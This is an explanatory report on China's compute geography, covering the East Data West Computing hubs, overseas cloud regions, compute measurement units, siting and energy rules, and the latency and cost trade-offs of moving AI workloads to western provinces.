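# China's national compute geography and overseas cloud expansion

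## Cloud regions, chips and the units used to count computing power

China plans much of its data centre building centrally. Since February 2022 a state programme, East Data West Computing, has steered construction towards eight designated regions, so that western provinces with plentiful renewable power and cooler weather can process data from the richer east. In *More Than Meets the AI*, an analysis for an Estonian defence think tank, Hanso (2025) counts it as China's fourth national transfer scheme, after those for water, electricity and gas. The state is also joining data centres into a network that can send computing jobs between provinces. Chinese cloud companies, led by Alibaba and Huawei, rent out computing power from data centres in dozens of places abroad, from Singapore to Mexico.

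Large AI systems need a great deal of computing power, and the United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips to China. Data centres in China, together with Chinese-run ones abroad, could form a second pool of computing power that the US government would have less control over than the American one. How much less depends on details of chips, buildings and ownership, and describing those details requires some technical terms.

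### What an AI data centre contains

A data centre is a building that houses servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Ordinary servers use general-purpose processors, which suit websites, databases and payroll. An AI server adds accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed for video games. The American company Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use, and Huawei's Ascend family is the main Chinese alternative. *SageServe* (2025), a paper on running language models in Microsoft's cloud, describes thousands of eight-GPU servers in a single location.

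Workloads, the jobs that run on these machines, fall into two broad kinds. Training produces a model by passing vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers a little after each batch. A large training run spreads this work over thousands of chips, which sit close together on very fast links because they have to exchange results constantly. The distance between the chips and the developer matters little. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) interviewed ten specialists from cloud companies, research and policy, and learned that developers elsewhere in the world could usually send their training jobs to American data centres without much loss of performance.

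Inference runs the finished model to produce answers or actions. A copy of a model often fits on one server or a handful, so a company can spread copies over many sites and add more as demand grows. Somebody is usually waiting for the answer, though, so network delay can matter. *SageServe* puts the typical delay between Microsoft's regions within the United States at about 50 milliseconds. That hardly matters to a person who waits several seconds for a chatbot to write a page, but it matters more to someone talking with a voice assistant, because the delay recurs in every exchange. When nobody is waiting, location matters much less, so a company that wants a million documents summarised by morning can send them almost anywhere.

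Models that reason at length before they answer have weakened the once reasonable assumption that inference is lighter work than training and can run on older chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues made that assumption in their 2023 data, judging Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip, possibly too slow for training but adequate for inference. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) cites OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, whose progress depended on using more computing power for each answer.

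### What a cloud region is, and why counting them misleads

A cloud company normally sells computing in a region rather than space in a particular building. A region is a geographic area, named after a nearby city, that contains one or more data centres the company owns or leases. Microsoft also defines its regions as having "one or more" data centres, so a region can be a single site.

Most regions are divided into availability zones, each with its own power and network connections, so a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and zones* lists 12 zones each for Beijing and Shanghai but only two each for Manila and Dubai, although each of the four counts as one region.

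Cloud regions differ in their chips as well as their size, and a region may have only ordinary servers. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues checked the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud providers, three American and three Chinese. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent GPUs in 101 of these regions, and the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, in nine. China had more GPU regions than the United States, 27 against 22, but none of them offered the H100, which was available in eight of the American regions.

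The same researchers repeated the count for nine providers in *AI Compute Sovereignty*. They found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were in 33 countries, nine of which had hardware suited only to inference. The United States had 26 AI regions and China had 22, five fewer than in 2023. China is unlikely to have lost AI capacity during two years of state-backed construction, which suggests that a count of regions does not follow capacity closely.

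Totals also depend on which companies a study counts. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) gives 238 regions for six providers, more than the Oxford team found for nine, because it includes Oracle and IBM and leaves out Huawei and Tencent. Its figure covers all public cloud regions, with or without AI chips.

The most useful figure would be the number of AI chips in each region, but cloud companies keep it secret. None of the ten specialists whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would give a number. Large customers learn little more. The *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023), a planning document from American particle physicists who wanted to run their experiments' computing on commercial clouds, reports that cloud companies will advise a customer on which region is big enough but disclose little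 about its capacity.

Alibaba's documents show that a cloud provider can offer AI services in far fewer regions than it has in total. Alibaba's public cloud has 32 regions, two of which it is closing. Model Studio, the hosted service through which customers send requests to Alibaba's Qwen models and others, has entry points in six: Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Virginia. Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes* lists ordinary inference in all six, but fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a customer's own data, only in Beijing. Alibaba Cloud also offers a separate platform for AI developers in more places, including Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Dubai, though its AI services still reach far fewer than 32 regions.

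### EFLOPS, H100-equivalents and PUE

Official Chinese figures give total computing power in EFLOPS, or billions of billions (10<sup>18</sup>) of calculations per second. These totals are hard to interpret without knowing the number format used in the calculations. A chip can store each number in 16 bits (FP16), 32 bits (FP32) or 64 bits (FP64). Using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less precise, and AI work tolerates the loss of precision well.

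Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 trillion calculations per second in FP32 and 1,979 trillion in FP16. The FP16 figure assumes "sparsity", in which the chip skips zeros in the data. Without it, the figure halves to about 989 trillion, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page. One EFLOPS is the output of roughly 1,010 H100s in FP16 without sparsity, or roughly 15,000 in FP32. The difference is a factor of nearly 15, rather than the two that halving the bits would suggest, because the chip does its FP16 work on circuits that Nvidia built for AI and its plain FP32 work on general ones. The ratio varies between chips, so no single conversion rate will turn an FP32 total into an FP16 total.

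China's best-known computing figure is its national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025, which Hanso reports as an FP32 figure. Reaching 300 EFLOPS would take about 4.5 million H100 chips in FP32, but about 300,000 in FP16. These conversions are not estimates of how many chips China owns. If a newspaper prints "300 EFLOPS" without the format, readers can't tell which amount it means.

Researchers outside China often count in H100-equivalents instead. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. (US export rules use a related score, total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number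 of bits.) The unit lets researchers compare sites with different hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend 910B and 910C chips, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity Epoch AI gives for the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

H100-equivalents are best read as a measure of peak arithmetic speed rather than useful output, a limitation that bears directly on Chinese hardware. They are based on the maker's specifications, and Epoch AI itself calls them an imperfect proxy. A chip with a high peak speed can spend much of its time waiting for data if its memory or its links to other chips are slow. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that accounts for memory and communication between chips.

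Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use, so a perfect score would be 1. A Chinese government plan of 2021 asked new data centres to get below 1.3. Horinger's computers have an estimated 170 megawatts of power. At a PUE of 1.3 the whole site would draw 221 megawatts, with the extra 51 going mostly to cooling and electrical losses. This overhead excludes the processors, memory and network equipment that servers contain alongside AI chips, because PUE counts them as computers. With both included, Epoch AI estimates that a whole AI data centre draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips. PUE also doesn't measure how much computing the chips do per unit of electricity, so a data centre full of obsolete chips can still have an excellent PUE.

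### Four facts about a workload, and three American powers

Which governments have some power over a computing job depends on where the machine is, who operates it, who designed and made the chip, and where the customer is based. If an Indonesian company rents Nvidia chips from Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia, the Malaysian government can inspect the building or cut off its electricity. China can give orders to Alibaba, which is a Chinese company wherever its machines are. The United States can attach conditions to the chips because an American company designed them, even if a Taiwanese company made them. Indonesia can regulate the customer.

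Hawkins and colleagues use versions of the first three to ask which countries have "compute sovereignty", and find that the answer depends on which fact is used. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, consider the customer's home, including the users' government among those that may claim authority over a data centre. They also stress that a government with a claim may not be able to enforce it. That depends on its means of enforcement, whether the company cooperates, and agreements with the other states involved.

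Their data give some idea of how often a data centre is in one country and its operator is from another. They collected data on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment value. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, accounting for 5% of investment value. The Chinese figures are probably too low because information about data centres in China is scarce and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of all projects.

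The cloud region a customer selects may not be where the model runs. A customer who enters Alibaba's Model Studio through Frankfurt can keep inference inside the European Union or choose a "global" scope. Under the global scope, Alibaba stores the customer's data in Frankfurt but can run the model in another country.

The four facts can also bring a single sale under conflicting rules. In 2026 Washington licensed the sale of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese customers on condition that the chips stay in China, but Beijing told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Washington had influence over the sale through the chip, and Beijing through the buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported that no H200s had shipped.

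The United States may be able to deny a workload hardware, see it, or stop it, and these are separate powers. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman similarly distinguished between observing what passes through a network's hub and cutting people off from it, and TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* applies their idea to computing power. For data centres, it helps to divide cutting people off into denying hardware and stopping workloads, because refusing to sell a chip requires different tools from halting a job on a chip already installed.

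The United States uses export controls to deny China access to advanced chips. The 2023 census found no H100s in Chinese cloud regions, which suggests that the controls worked on the public market, though one of the specialists interviewed thought that smuggled chips would more likely end up in private clusters. The clearest legal instrument for gaining access to data is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires US-based providers to hand over data that the government requests, wherever they store it and whoever made the chips.

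In June 2026, the Trump administration directed the American developer Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline the same day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The administration was able to stop use of the models by ordering the company that controlled them, without access to a foreign data centre or a new rule about hardware.

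When a Chinese operator runs a Chinese model, the United States has no such American company to instruct. The operator may still depend on American chips, as Alibaba does in the Johor example, but refusing to sell chips does not affect those that have already arrived. There are therefore three questions about China's data centres at home and abroad: how much AI work can run on them where the United States cannot deny the hardware, how much where it cannot see the use, and how much where it cannot stop it?

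## How East Data West Computing decides where data centres are built

Companies, many of them state-owned, build the data centres in East Data West Computing. Government agencies choose where they want data centres and steer builders there with permits, energy quotas, efficiency limits, electricity prices and subsidies. Few of these tools effectively ban building elsewhere, and some make the favoured places harder to build in.

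### From a 2020 study to the 15th Five-Year Plan

Hanso traces the programme to a March 2020 study by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central planning agency, of how data could move between regions. A pilot followed that September in Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu province in the north-west. According to Huld's *Eastern Data, Western Computing*, the NDRC, the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the National Energy Administration jointly proposed a nationwide system of data centres at the end of the year.

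The government's *Computing Hub Implementation Plan* (May 2021) named eight hubs, gave each a role, and required the regions concerned to draft building plans for the four agencies to assess. It also warned against everyone rushing to build at once and leaving supply out of step with demand, a warning Beijing has had to repeat since.

The agencies approved the first four hubs in December 2021 and the rest in February 2022, according to *China's Economic Planners Launch Four More National Data Center Clusters* (Smolaks, 2022). The NDRC announced the full launch on 17 February.

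From the start, officials compared the programme with China's earlier transfer projects. China Daily quotes one official, Sun Wei, calling for a single national layout like those of South-to-North Water Diversion and West-to-East Power Transmission. Those two projects and a west-to-east gas pipeline scheme date from the early 2000s. Water flows from the humid south to the dry north, and electricity and gas flow from the west to the coast. Under East Data West Computing, data travels west from the coast for processing, and the results are sent back.

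The comparison is slightly too favourable to the programme. A dry northern city has few other sources of water, but a company in Shanghai can usually run its computing jobs nearby, so a western data centre has to compete for customers. Huld warned in 2022 that the plan relied more on potential demand than on existing demand. The power lines can also reduce the need to build in the west, since they can bring western electricity to data centres on the coast.

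In October 2023 Beijing launched a National Data Administration, which now does much of the programme's coordination. Two months later the administration, the NDRC and three other authorities issued a plan to speed up the programme, as Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reported. Most of the detailed siting rules come from the *Special Action Plan for Green and Low-Carbon Development of Data Centres* (2024). One of its goals was to place more than 60% of new computing capacity in the hub regions by the end of 2025.

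The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) continues the programme and calls for the "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads that phrase as the central government taking back control over where capacity goes. She writes that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without regard to the local grid or to demand.

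### Eight hubs and ten clusters

A hub is a whole region, and a cluster is a smaller zone inside it that the government has picked for large data centres.

| Hub | Cluster | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Hebei province, north-west of Beijing |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta demonstration zone | Parts of Shanghai and the neighbouring cities of Suzhou and Jiaxing |
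| | Wuhu | Anhui province, up the Yangtze from Shanghai |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | The north of Guangdong province, inland from Guangzhou |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu | Around Chengdu, in Sichuan province |
| | Chongqing | Chongqing, south-east of Chengdu |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | The mountainous south-west, beside the city of Guiyang |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | The north, near the regional capital, Hohhot |
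| Gansu | Qingyang | The eastern end of Gansu, about an hour by fast train from Xi'an |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | A small region in the dry north-west |

The first three hubs cover China's rich east. The fourth surrounds Chengdu and Chongqing, two very large cities deep in the interior. The 2021 hub plan groups it with the eastern three because it has many users and strong demand of its own, although Huld counts it among five western hubs. The division of labour follows the plan's grouping. These four hubs mainly serve nearby customers, while the hubs in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia prioritise jobs that can wait, such as backups and offline analysis.

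Huld also relays an official explanation of which hubs should send data to which. The Beijing region sends data to Inner Mongolia and Gansu, the Yangtze delta to Gansu and Chengdu-Chongqing, and the Greater Bay Area to Guizhou. Chengdu-Chongqing also sends data to Gansu and Guizhou. Ningxia is not on the list, although it has since attracted several large investors.

Most of the eastern clusters are also some distance from the largest cities. Zhangjiakou, Wuhu and Shaoguan lie towards the edges of their regions, where land is cheaper. China Daily (2022) reported that data centres in the developed hubs would gradually move away from major cities, so the programme pushes them out of Beijing and Shanghai as well as towards the west.

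The eight hubs held more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, according to *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026), a People's Daily Online article reprinted by the People's Government of Hunan Province. Since the hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, the figure doesn't show how much capacity is in the west.

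The 2021 hub plan allowed up to two clusters in each of the four multi-province hubs and one in each of the others, for a maximum of 12. The agencies approved ten. The plan also left room for more hubs later, and local governments are already building outside the official ones. Xinjiang, in the far west, is not a hub, but Hanso reports that a state-run corporation there had 37 data centres by 2025 and ten more under construction. Chongqing's municipal government (2026) plans to use capacity in Xinjiang, and supports companies that want to help build a "Chongqing (Xinjiang)" computing base with clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips.

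### Permits and energy quotas

Chinese provinces have targets for cutting the energy they use per unit of economic output. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity, so a province close to missing its target has a reason to turn one away. Energy quotas are therefore valuable, and under the 2021 hub plan, the NDRC and its partner agencies help qualifying projects inside a cluster to get one. Provincial governments also allocate quotas directly to the clusters. A company building outside the clusters is not promised this help.

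The NDRC also leads the energy review, in which officials examine a new project's efficiency and its plans for renewable power. The 2024 action plan tightened the review for most data centres but required local governments to speed it up for AI centres in the state's national AI layout and to guarantee those centres' power supply. A project on the national list therefore has an advantage that location alone doesn't give.

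The general siting rule is that new large and very large data centres should go first to the hub clusters. The NDRC shares responsibility for the rule with the industry ministry, the energy administration and the data administration. The action plan calls the programme's map a rigid constraint, but the rule gives the clusters priority without requiring every large data centre to be built in them. Local governments may still plan smaller data centres for local needs.

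Under a separate rule, a city should "in principle" plan no new clusters or large projects if servers occupy less than 50% of the racks in its data centres. Read strictly, this could have stopped large new projects in some of the places where Beijing most wants them. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association that in 2025 put rack use in Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei, all sites in the programme, at between 34% and 41%. However, the rule applies to a whole city rather than a cluster, and "in principle" allows officials to make exceptions.

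### Efficiency limits and green power

The NDRC also leads on efficiency limits, working with the industry ministry and the data administration. In 2022 the ceiling for PUE was 1.25 in the east and 1.2 in the west, where colder air makes cooling easier. The 2024 action plan required every new or expanded large data centre to get down to 1.25 by the end of 2025 and set a ceiling of 1.2 for projects in the hubs, so builders in the Shaoguan cluster in subtropical Guangdong must now meet the limit previously set for the west.

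A company outside the hubs therefore gets a slightly looser limit. A site there whose computers draw 100 megawatts is allowed 5 megawatts more overhead, which is probably too little to decide where anyone builds.

Older data centres keep average PUE well above the limits for new ones. The Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网) reported that an official of the National Data Administration put the average in the hub clusters at about 1.3, with the best site at 1.04. The rules are not unusually strict by international standards. Germany expects 1.2 from its newest facilities, according to the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators.

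Inspections help enforce the limits. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization (2026) ordered checks on the energy use of heavy industrial users, including computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks. A standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is only about 2 megawatts, and the checks would cover a medium-sized data centre.

The green power rule is more demanding. New data centres in the hubs must get over 80% of their electricity from renewable sources, up from 50% in 2021, according to chinapolicy's *the AI+ energy action plan* (August 2026). The four agencies behind the siting rule are also behind this one. Outside the hubs, the 2024 action plan sets no fixed share and only requires new projects to use more renewable power each year.

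A data centre can meet the 80% rule without running on wind and solar power at every hour. It can sign contracts with renewable generators, or buy certificates that let it claim renewable electricity while it draws ordinary power from the grid. A direct line to a solar or wind farm ties a data centre more closely to renewable supply, and China is starting to build such lines. A 500-megawatt solar plant began supplying Zhongwei's data centres directly on 2 May 2026 (Huanqiu, 2026). In 2025, Zhongwei's computing park got just over 65% of its power from green sources, below the 80% required only of new data centres.

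Even at a showcase "zero-carbon" computing base in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, a dedicated wind, solar and storage station covers only about 40% of the 2.1 terawatt-hours a year that the base would use at full size. The operator buys some of the remainder on the green power market and relies on the public grid as a last resort. The Next Web (2026) reports that renewables supplied around 11% of the power for AI data centres as a whole in 2023, and that the official target is roughly 80% by 2030.

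### Electricity prices, land and subsidies

A state research institute cited by Huanqiu estimates that electricity makes up 60% to 70% of a data centre's operating costs, so a discount on power is one of the best offers a local government can make. The 2024 action plan ordered the removal of the power discounts that local governments had given to energy-hungry industries, and told the NDRC to study tiered prices under which inefficient data centres would pay more.

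The central government has been replacing local discounts with direct power lines. A rule of May 2026 lets several users share a direct connection to a renewable plant and gives computing facilities priority. The energy plan for 2026 to 2030, which Pan and Baptista reported for Reuters in June, supports such connections for data centres. Electricity from a direct line still costs more than subsidised grid power, according to Wang Yongzhen of the Beijing Institute of Technology, whom chinapolicy cites.

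Local governments control most land. Qingyang set aside more than 17,000 mu (over 1,100 hectares) for its computing park, according to Yang and He (2022) in *China Securities Journal*. The 2021 hub plan also includes a promise of land and water for data centres.

Subsidies and tax breaks come from several levels of government. At the centre, the NDRC shares responsibility for them with the finance ministry, the tax administration, the central bank and the financial regulator, and the 2024 action plan directs these bodies to support efficient equipment and green lending. Local governments have also paid for construction, which encouraged companies to put up buildings and collect the money before finding customers. According to Hanso, Zhongwei changed its terms and now rewards builders only after they have found clients and installed the equipment. This local rule addresses the problem of empty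 buildings more directly than most of the national rules do.

The clusters mainly offer companies permission to build, energy quotas, land and good network connections. The connections are good because the 2021 hub plan concentrates new internet exchange points around the clusters. In return, companies must meet the tighter PUE limit, the green power rule and any entry standards the cluster sets. A bank can still build a small data centre in central Shanghai for fast trading, because the hub plan leaves space in cities for sites that need very short delays. A company planning a huge new campus has the most to lose by building outside the clusters.

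### Who has invested

State-owned telecom operators are probably the leading investors. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom each appear in at least four hubs in Hanso's list, which draws on a Chinese trade publication. Huawei has invested in Wuhu, Horinger and Guizhou, and Tencent in Ningxia and Guizhou. Alibaba is listed only in Zhangjiakou, the cluster nearest Beijing. Several banks chose Horinger or Guizhou. The only foreign company listed is Amazon Web Services, in Ningxia.

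Some of these sites owe little to the programme. In 2022, only months after the launch, Lin of Huanqiu (2022) counted seven very large data centres built or under construction in Gui'an, in Guizhou, including Huawei's, Tencent's and those of two telecom operators. Projects on that scale take more than a few months to plan and build, so in Guizhou, at least, the government put its hub where the industry had already gathered.

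Qingyang came much closer to starting from scratch. In the first half of 2022 it began seven projects worth 1.98 billion yuan in total. On one morning in February 2023 it started ten more, worth 23.26 billion yuan, according to Huanqiu (2023). The builders included China Telecom, the data centre company Chindata and the state-owned China Energy Engineering.

These sums are hard to reconcile with the national total. Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, put direct investment in all eight hubs at more than 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) by June 2024, and total investment, including what the direct spending had drawn in, at more than 200 billion yuan. Qingyang's ten projects alone would make up over half of the direct figure. The sums announced at ground-breaking ceremonies probably include everything a company intends to spend over many years, while Liu's figure covers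 money already invested, so the announcements are a poor guide to how much has been built.

### Cheaper, greener computing and regional development

The programme aims to run computing where electricity is cheap and clean, and to bring industry to poorer regions. Qingyang, a small inland city, is a good example of the second aim. It plans to have 800,000 racks, 100 billion yuan of annual output and 30,000 jobs. At 2.5 kilowatts a rack, that is 2 gigawatts of computing equipment.

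Local and national aims are compatible as long as western data centres are full. When they are not, local governments still benefit from the construction work and investment figures, even though the country is left with idle buildings. The 50% rule and Zhongwei's payment terms are both meant to realign local incentives with the national aim.

Eastern cities have their own reason to hold back, because they lose output and tax revenue when a data centre goes to Gansu instead. In June 2022 Wang Jiandong of the State Information Center, a government research body, told *China Securities Journal* that eastern cities should share GDP and tax receipts with the central and western cities that host their computing. The 2024 action plan called for a better division of the benefits and encouraged eastern and western regions to pair up. It set out no formula for sharing output or tax revenue, so eastern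 cities still have little to gain from sending data centres west.

The goals of cheap and clean power can also conflict. Yue Hao, an engineer at a State Grid subsidiary, calls this an "impossible triangle" because data centre operators want power that is secure, green and low-cost, but improving one of these tends to worsen another. Green power sells at a premium, and covering the hours without sun or wind means paying for batteries or grid backup.

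Beijing's newest siting policy is the National Development and Reform Commission's *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026), issued in April 2026 with the energy and data administrations and the industry ministry. Under the plan, according to GMT8 Press' *Four departments* (2026), computing facilities should gather in areas rich in new energy, and selected regions should test AI sites of about a gigawatt together with their own energy systems. Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) suggests that Beijing also appears to want data centres to use up surplus renewable power. If so, the west's solar and wind farms would be a reason to build data centres there even without customer demand.

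Joint planning is also difficult because computing centres and substations take very different amounts of time to build. Wang Zesen, a State Grid researcher, estimates that a computing centre takes about eight months and the substation that supports it three to five years. If planners wait for the computing centre before starting on the grid, its chips may sit without power, but building the grid first means guessing years ahead how much computing will move west.

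## Which computing jobs can move west, by delay and cost

How much computing can move west depends on how long a signal takes to get there and back, how much data must move with the job, and how much cheaper electricity is there. Public figures allow a rough estimate of each. Delay is a small obstacle for most AI jobs, though companies often give it as a reason to keep work in the east.

### Delay

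Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre of optical fibre. Over 1,500 km of cable, roughly the straight-line distance from Qingyang to Guangzhou, a signal needs 7.5 milliseconds each way, or 15 for the round trip. Better equipment can't shorten that, and real routes are slower because cables bend and switches take time to pass data on. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies, set a 2025 goal that direct links between hub clusters have no more than 1.5 times the theoretical delay. On a 1,500 km route, that allows 22.5 milliseconds for a round trip.

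An earlier official target for delay was 20 milliseconds, which Hanso lists among the goals of a 2021 plan for new data centres. Light travels 4,000 km through fibre in that time, so a site can be up to 2,000 km away by cable if the target covers the round trip, or 4,000 km if it covers only one direction. Either way, the target rules out few routes between the coast and the western hubs, provided the cables run fairly directly.

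China Mobile, which runs a large data centre in Qingyang, puts the delay from there at 6 milliseconds to Chengdu-Chongqing, 8 to the Beijing region, 12 to the Yangtze delta and 15 to the Greater Bay Area, according to Chen (2026) in *China Electronics News*. These are probably one-way figures, because Beijing is about 900 km from Qingyang and a round trip would take 9 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable, more than the 8 reported. If so, round trips take 12 to 30 milliseconds.

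Roundabout routes cause some of the delay. Hanso reports that data from Qingyang first goes west to Lanzhou and then south-east to Xi'an before it heads for the coast. Those two legs total about 850 km in straight lines, whereas Xi'an is only 255 km from Qingyang. The extra 600 km or so add about 6 milliseconds to a round trip. The detour may not affect every network, since Yang and He wrote in 2022 that Qingyang already had a direct link to the national internet backbone in Xi'an. Where the detour exists, it probably affects the price of a line more than its speed.

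A language model must process the whole request before producing the first word of an answer, and on a busy service the request may also wait in a queue. If this takes half a second, which is fairly quick for a large model, a 30-millisecond round trip makes the wait 6% longer. If the model reasons for ten seconds first, the increase is 0.3%. The round trip adds this delay only once per answer, because the server sends the words one after another without waiting for a reply.

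AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are more exposed to network delay. If an agent in Qingyang queries a database in Shenzhen 200 times in sequence, the network adds six seconds. That hardly matters in a task that takes an hour, but it would annoy a customer waiting on the phone. Moving the database west as well removes most of the delay.

MIIT names high-frequency trading, cloud gaming and vehicles that communicate with roadside equipment among the jobs that need low delay, but doesn't give a limit for each. High-frequency traders compete over microseconds, so 30 milliseconds is far too long for them. In cloud gaming, a distant server draws the picture and sends it to the player's screen. At 60 frames a second, a new frame appears every 17 milliseconds, so using a server in Qingyang would delay the picture by almost two more frames. A car at 100 km an hour travels about 80 cm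 in 30 milliseconds, which is too far if a remote computer decides when to brake.

For jobs like these, China is improving the links inside cities. Science and Technology Daily's *Superfast Computing Planned for Urban AI* (2025) describes a 2027 target of less than one millisecond of one-way delay between medium-sized or larger computing centres in the same metropolitan area. Light travels only 200 km through fibre in a millisecond, so no upgrade could make the delay between Qingyang and Shanghai that short.

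### Data volume and the price of a line

A job that tolerates any delay may still involve too much data to move. A training dataset of 100 terabytes, a plausible size if it includes images or video, would take about 9.3 days to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line running at full speed. Hanso puts the rent of a private line of that size at about RMB 160,000 (around $23,000) a month, and reports that the rent makes up 75% of the total cost of some computing tasks. The share is likely to be highest when a customer needs the line for a few days but has to pay for the whole month. A 10-gigabit line would move the same data in about 22 hours, but its rent is higher.

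Text requests are tiny by comparison. If a question and its answer total 20 kilobytes, or several pages of text, 100 terabytes would hold five billion exchanges. The 1-gigabit line could carry about 6,000 exchanges a second, so its rent adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer.

Live video is much harder to move. A thousand cameras that each send 4 megabits a second would fill four of these lines around the clock and cost RMB 640,000 a month. It usually makes more sense to analyse the video near the cameras and send only the results.

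Some customers ship hard disks or even whole storage cabinets instead of using the network, which is slow and can damage the data, according to a white paper on scheduling for the programme by Purple Mountain Laboratories (2025), a research institute in Nanjing. For archives, large cloud companies post a storage device to the customer, copy the data onto it and carry it to an entry point on their own network. The institute proposes that customers instead rent a fast line by the hour, opened within minutes, and send their backups when the network is quiet. Sending 100 terabytes at 100 gigabits a second would take 2.2 hours. The institute has an interest in the proposal, which is based on its own network project, and the idea will help only if the hourly price is low.

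A model trained in the west has to be sent back east if it is to serve users from data centres there, but the file is small enough to send quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, takes up about a terabyte, which the 1-gigabit line can carry in a little over two hours.

### What cheap electricity is worth

Subsidised power costs as little as RMB 0.35 to 0.36 per kilowatt-hour in several western and northern regions, compared with more than RMB 0.6 elsewhere, according to Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants’ Struggle to Power AI Data Center Boom* (2025). China Mobile pays RMB 0.398 per kilowatt-hour at its Qingyang site. A company manager told Chen that this is RMB 0.2 to 0.3 below prices in the east.

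A data centre whose computers draw 100 megawatts, with a PUE of 1.2, uses 120 megawatts in total, or about 1.05 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full load. Power that is RMB 0.2 per kilowatt-hour cheaper would save it about RMB 210 million (roughly $30 million) a year, and a difference of RMB 0.3 would save about RMB 315 million.

These are large sums, but an AI data centre costs far more. Epoch AI's *Google Kansas City East* projects a capital cost of $4.0 billion for an American site with 105 megawatts of computers, so a saving of $30 million a year is less than 1% of the capital cost. Chinese sites are cheaper. In ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, Aqib Zakaria estimates that a 400-megawatt site in China would need $2.4 billion for construction and $4.2 billion for Huawei hardware. At that rate, 120 megawatts would cost about $2 billion, and the yearly saving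 would be about 1.5% of that.

Idle chips can quickly cancel the saving from cheaper power. If the hardware in this 120-megawatt site costs $1.25 billion and lasts three years, as Zakaria assumes, every idle week wastes about $8 million. A company that waits four weeks longer in the west for a grid connection, a repair or a customer loses as much as it would save on power in a year.

Cheap power matters more for data centres that use Huawei's chips than for those that use Nvidia's. By Zakaria's estimate, a 400-megawatt site full of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems could do only about half as much training work as one full of Nvidia's GB200 systems, so each unit of work takes about twice as much electricity. US export controls push Chinese companies towards Huawei, which strengthens the case for building where power is cheap.

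Line and power prices give a rough break-even point for moving a job west. A 1-gigabit line running at full speed all month carries 324 terabytes, at a cost of nearly RMB 500 per terabyte. If power is RMB 0.2 per kilowatt-hour cheaper in the west and the PUE is 1.2, each kilowatt-hour of computing moved there saves RMB 0.24. A job therefore has to use about 2,000 kilowatt-hours of computing for each terabyte moved to break even. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, would take more than eight days to use that much. In less than a day, a training run on a thousand such servers would save enough to cover the cost of moving a 100-terabyte dataset, but a quick search through a large archive would not save enough to cover the cost of moving the archive.

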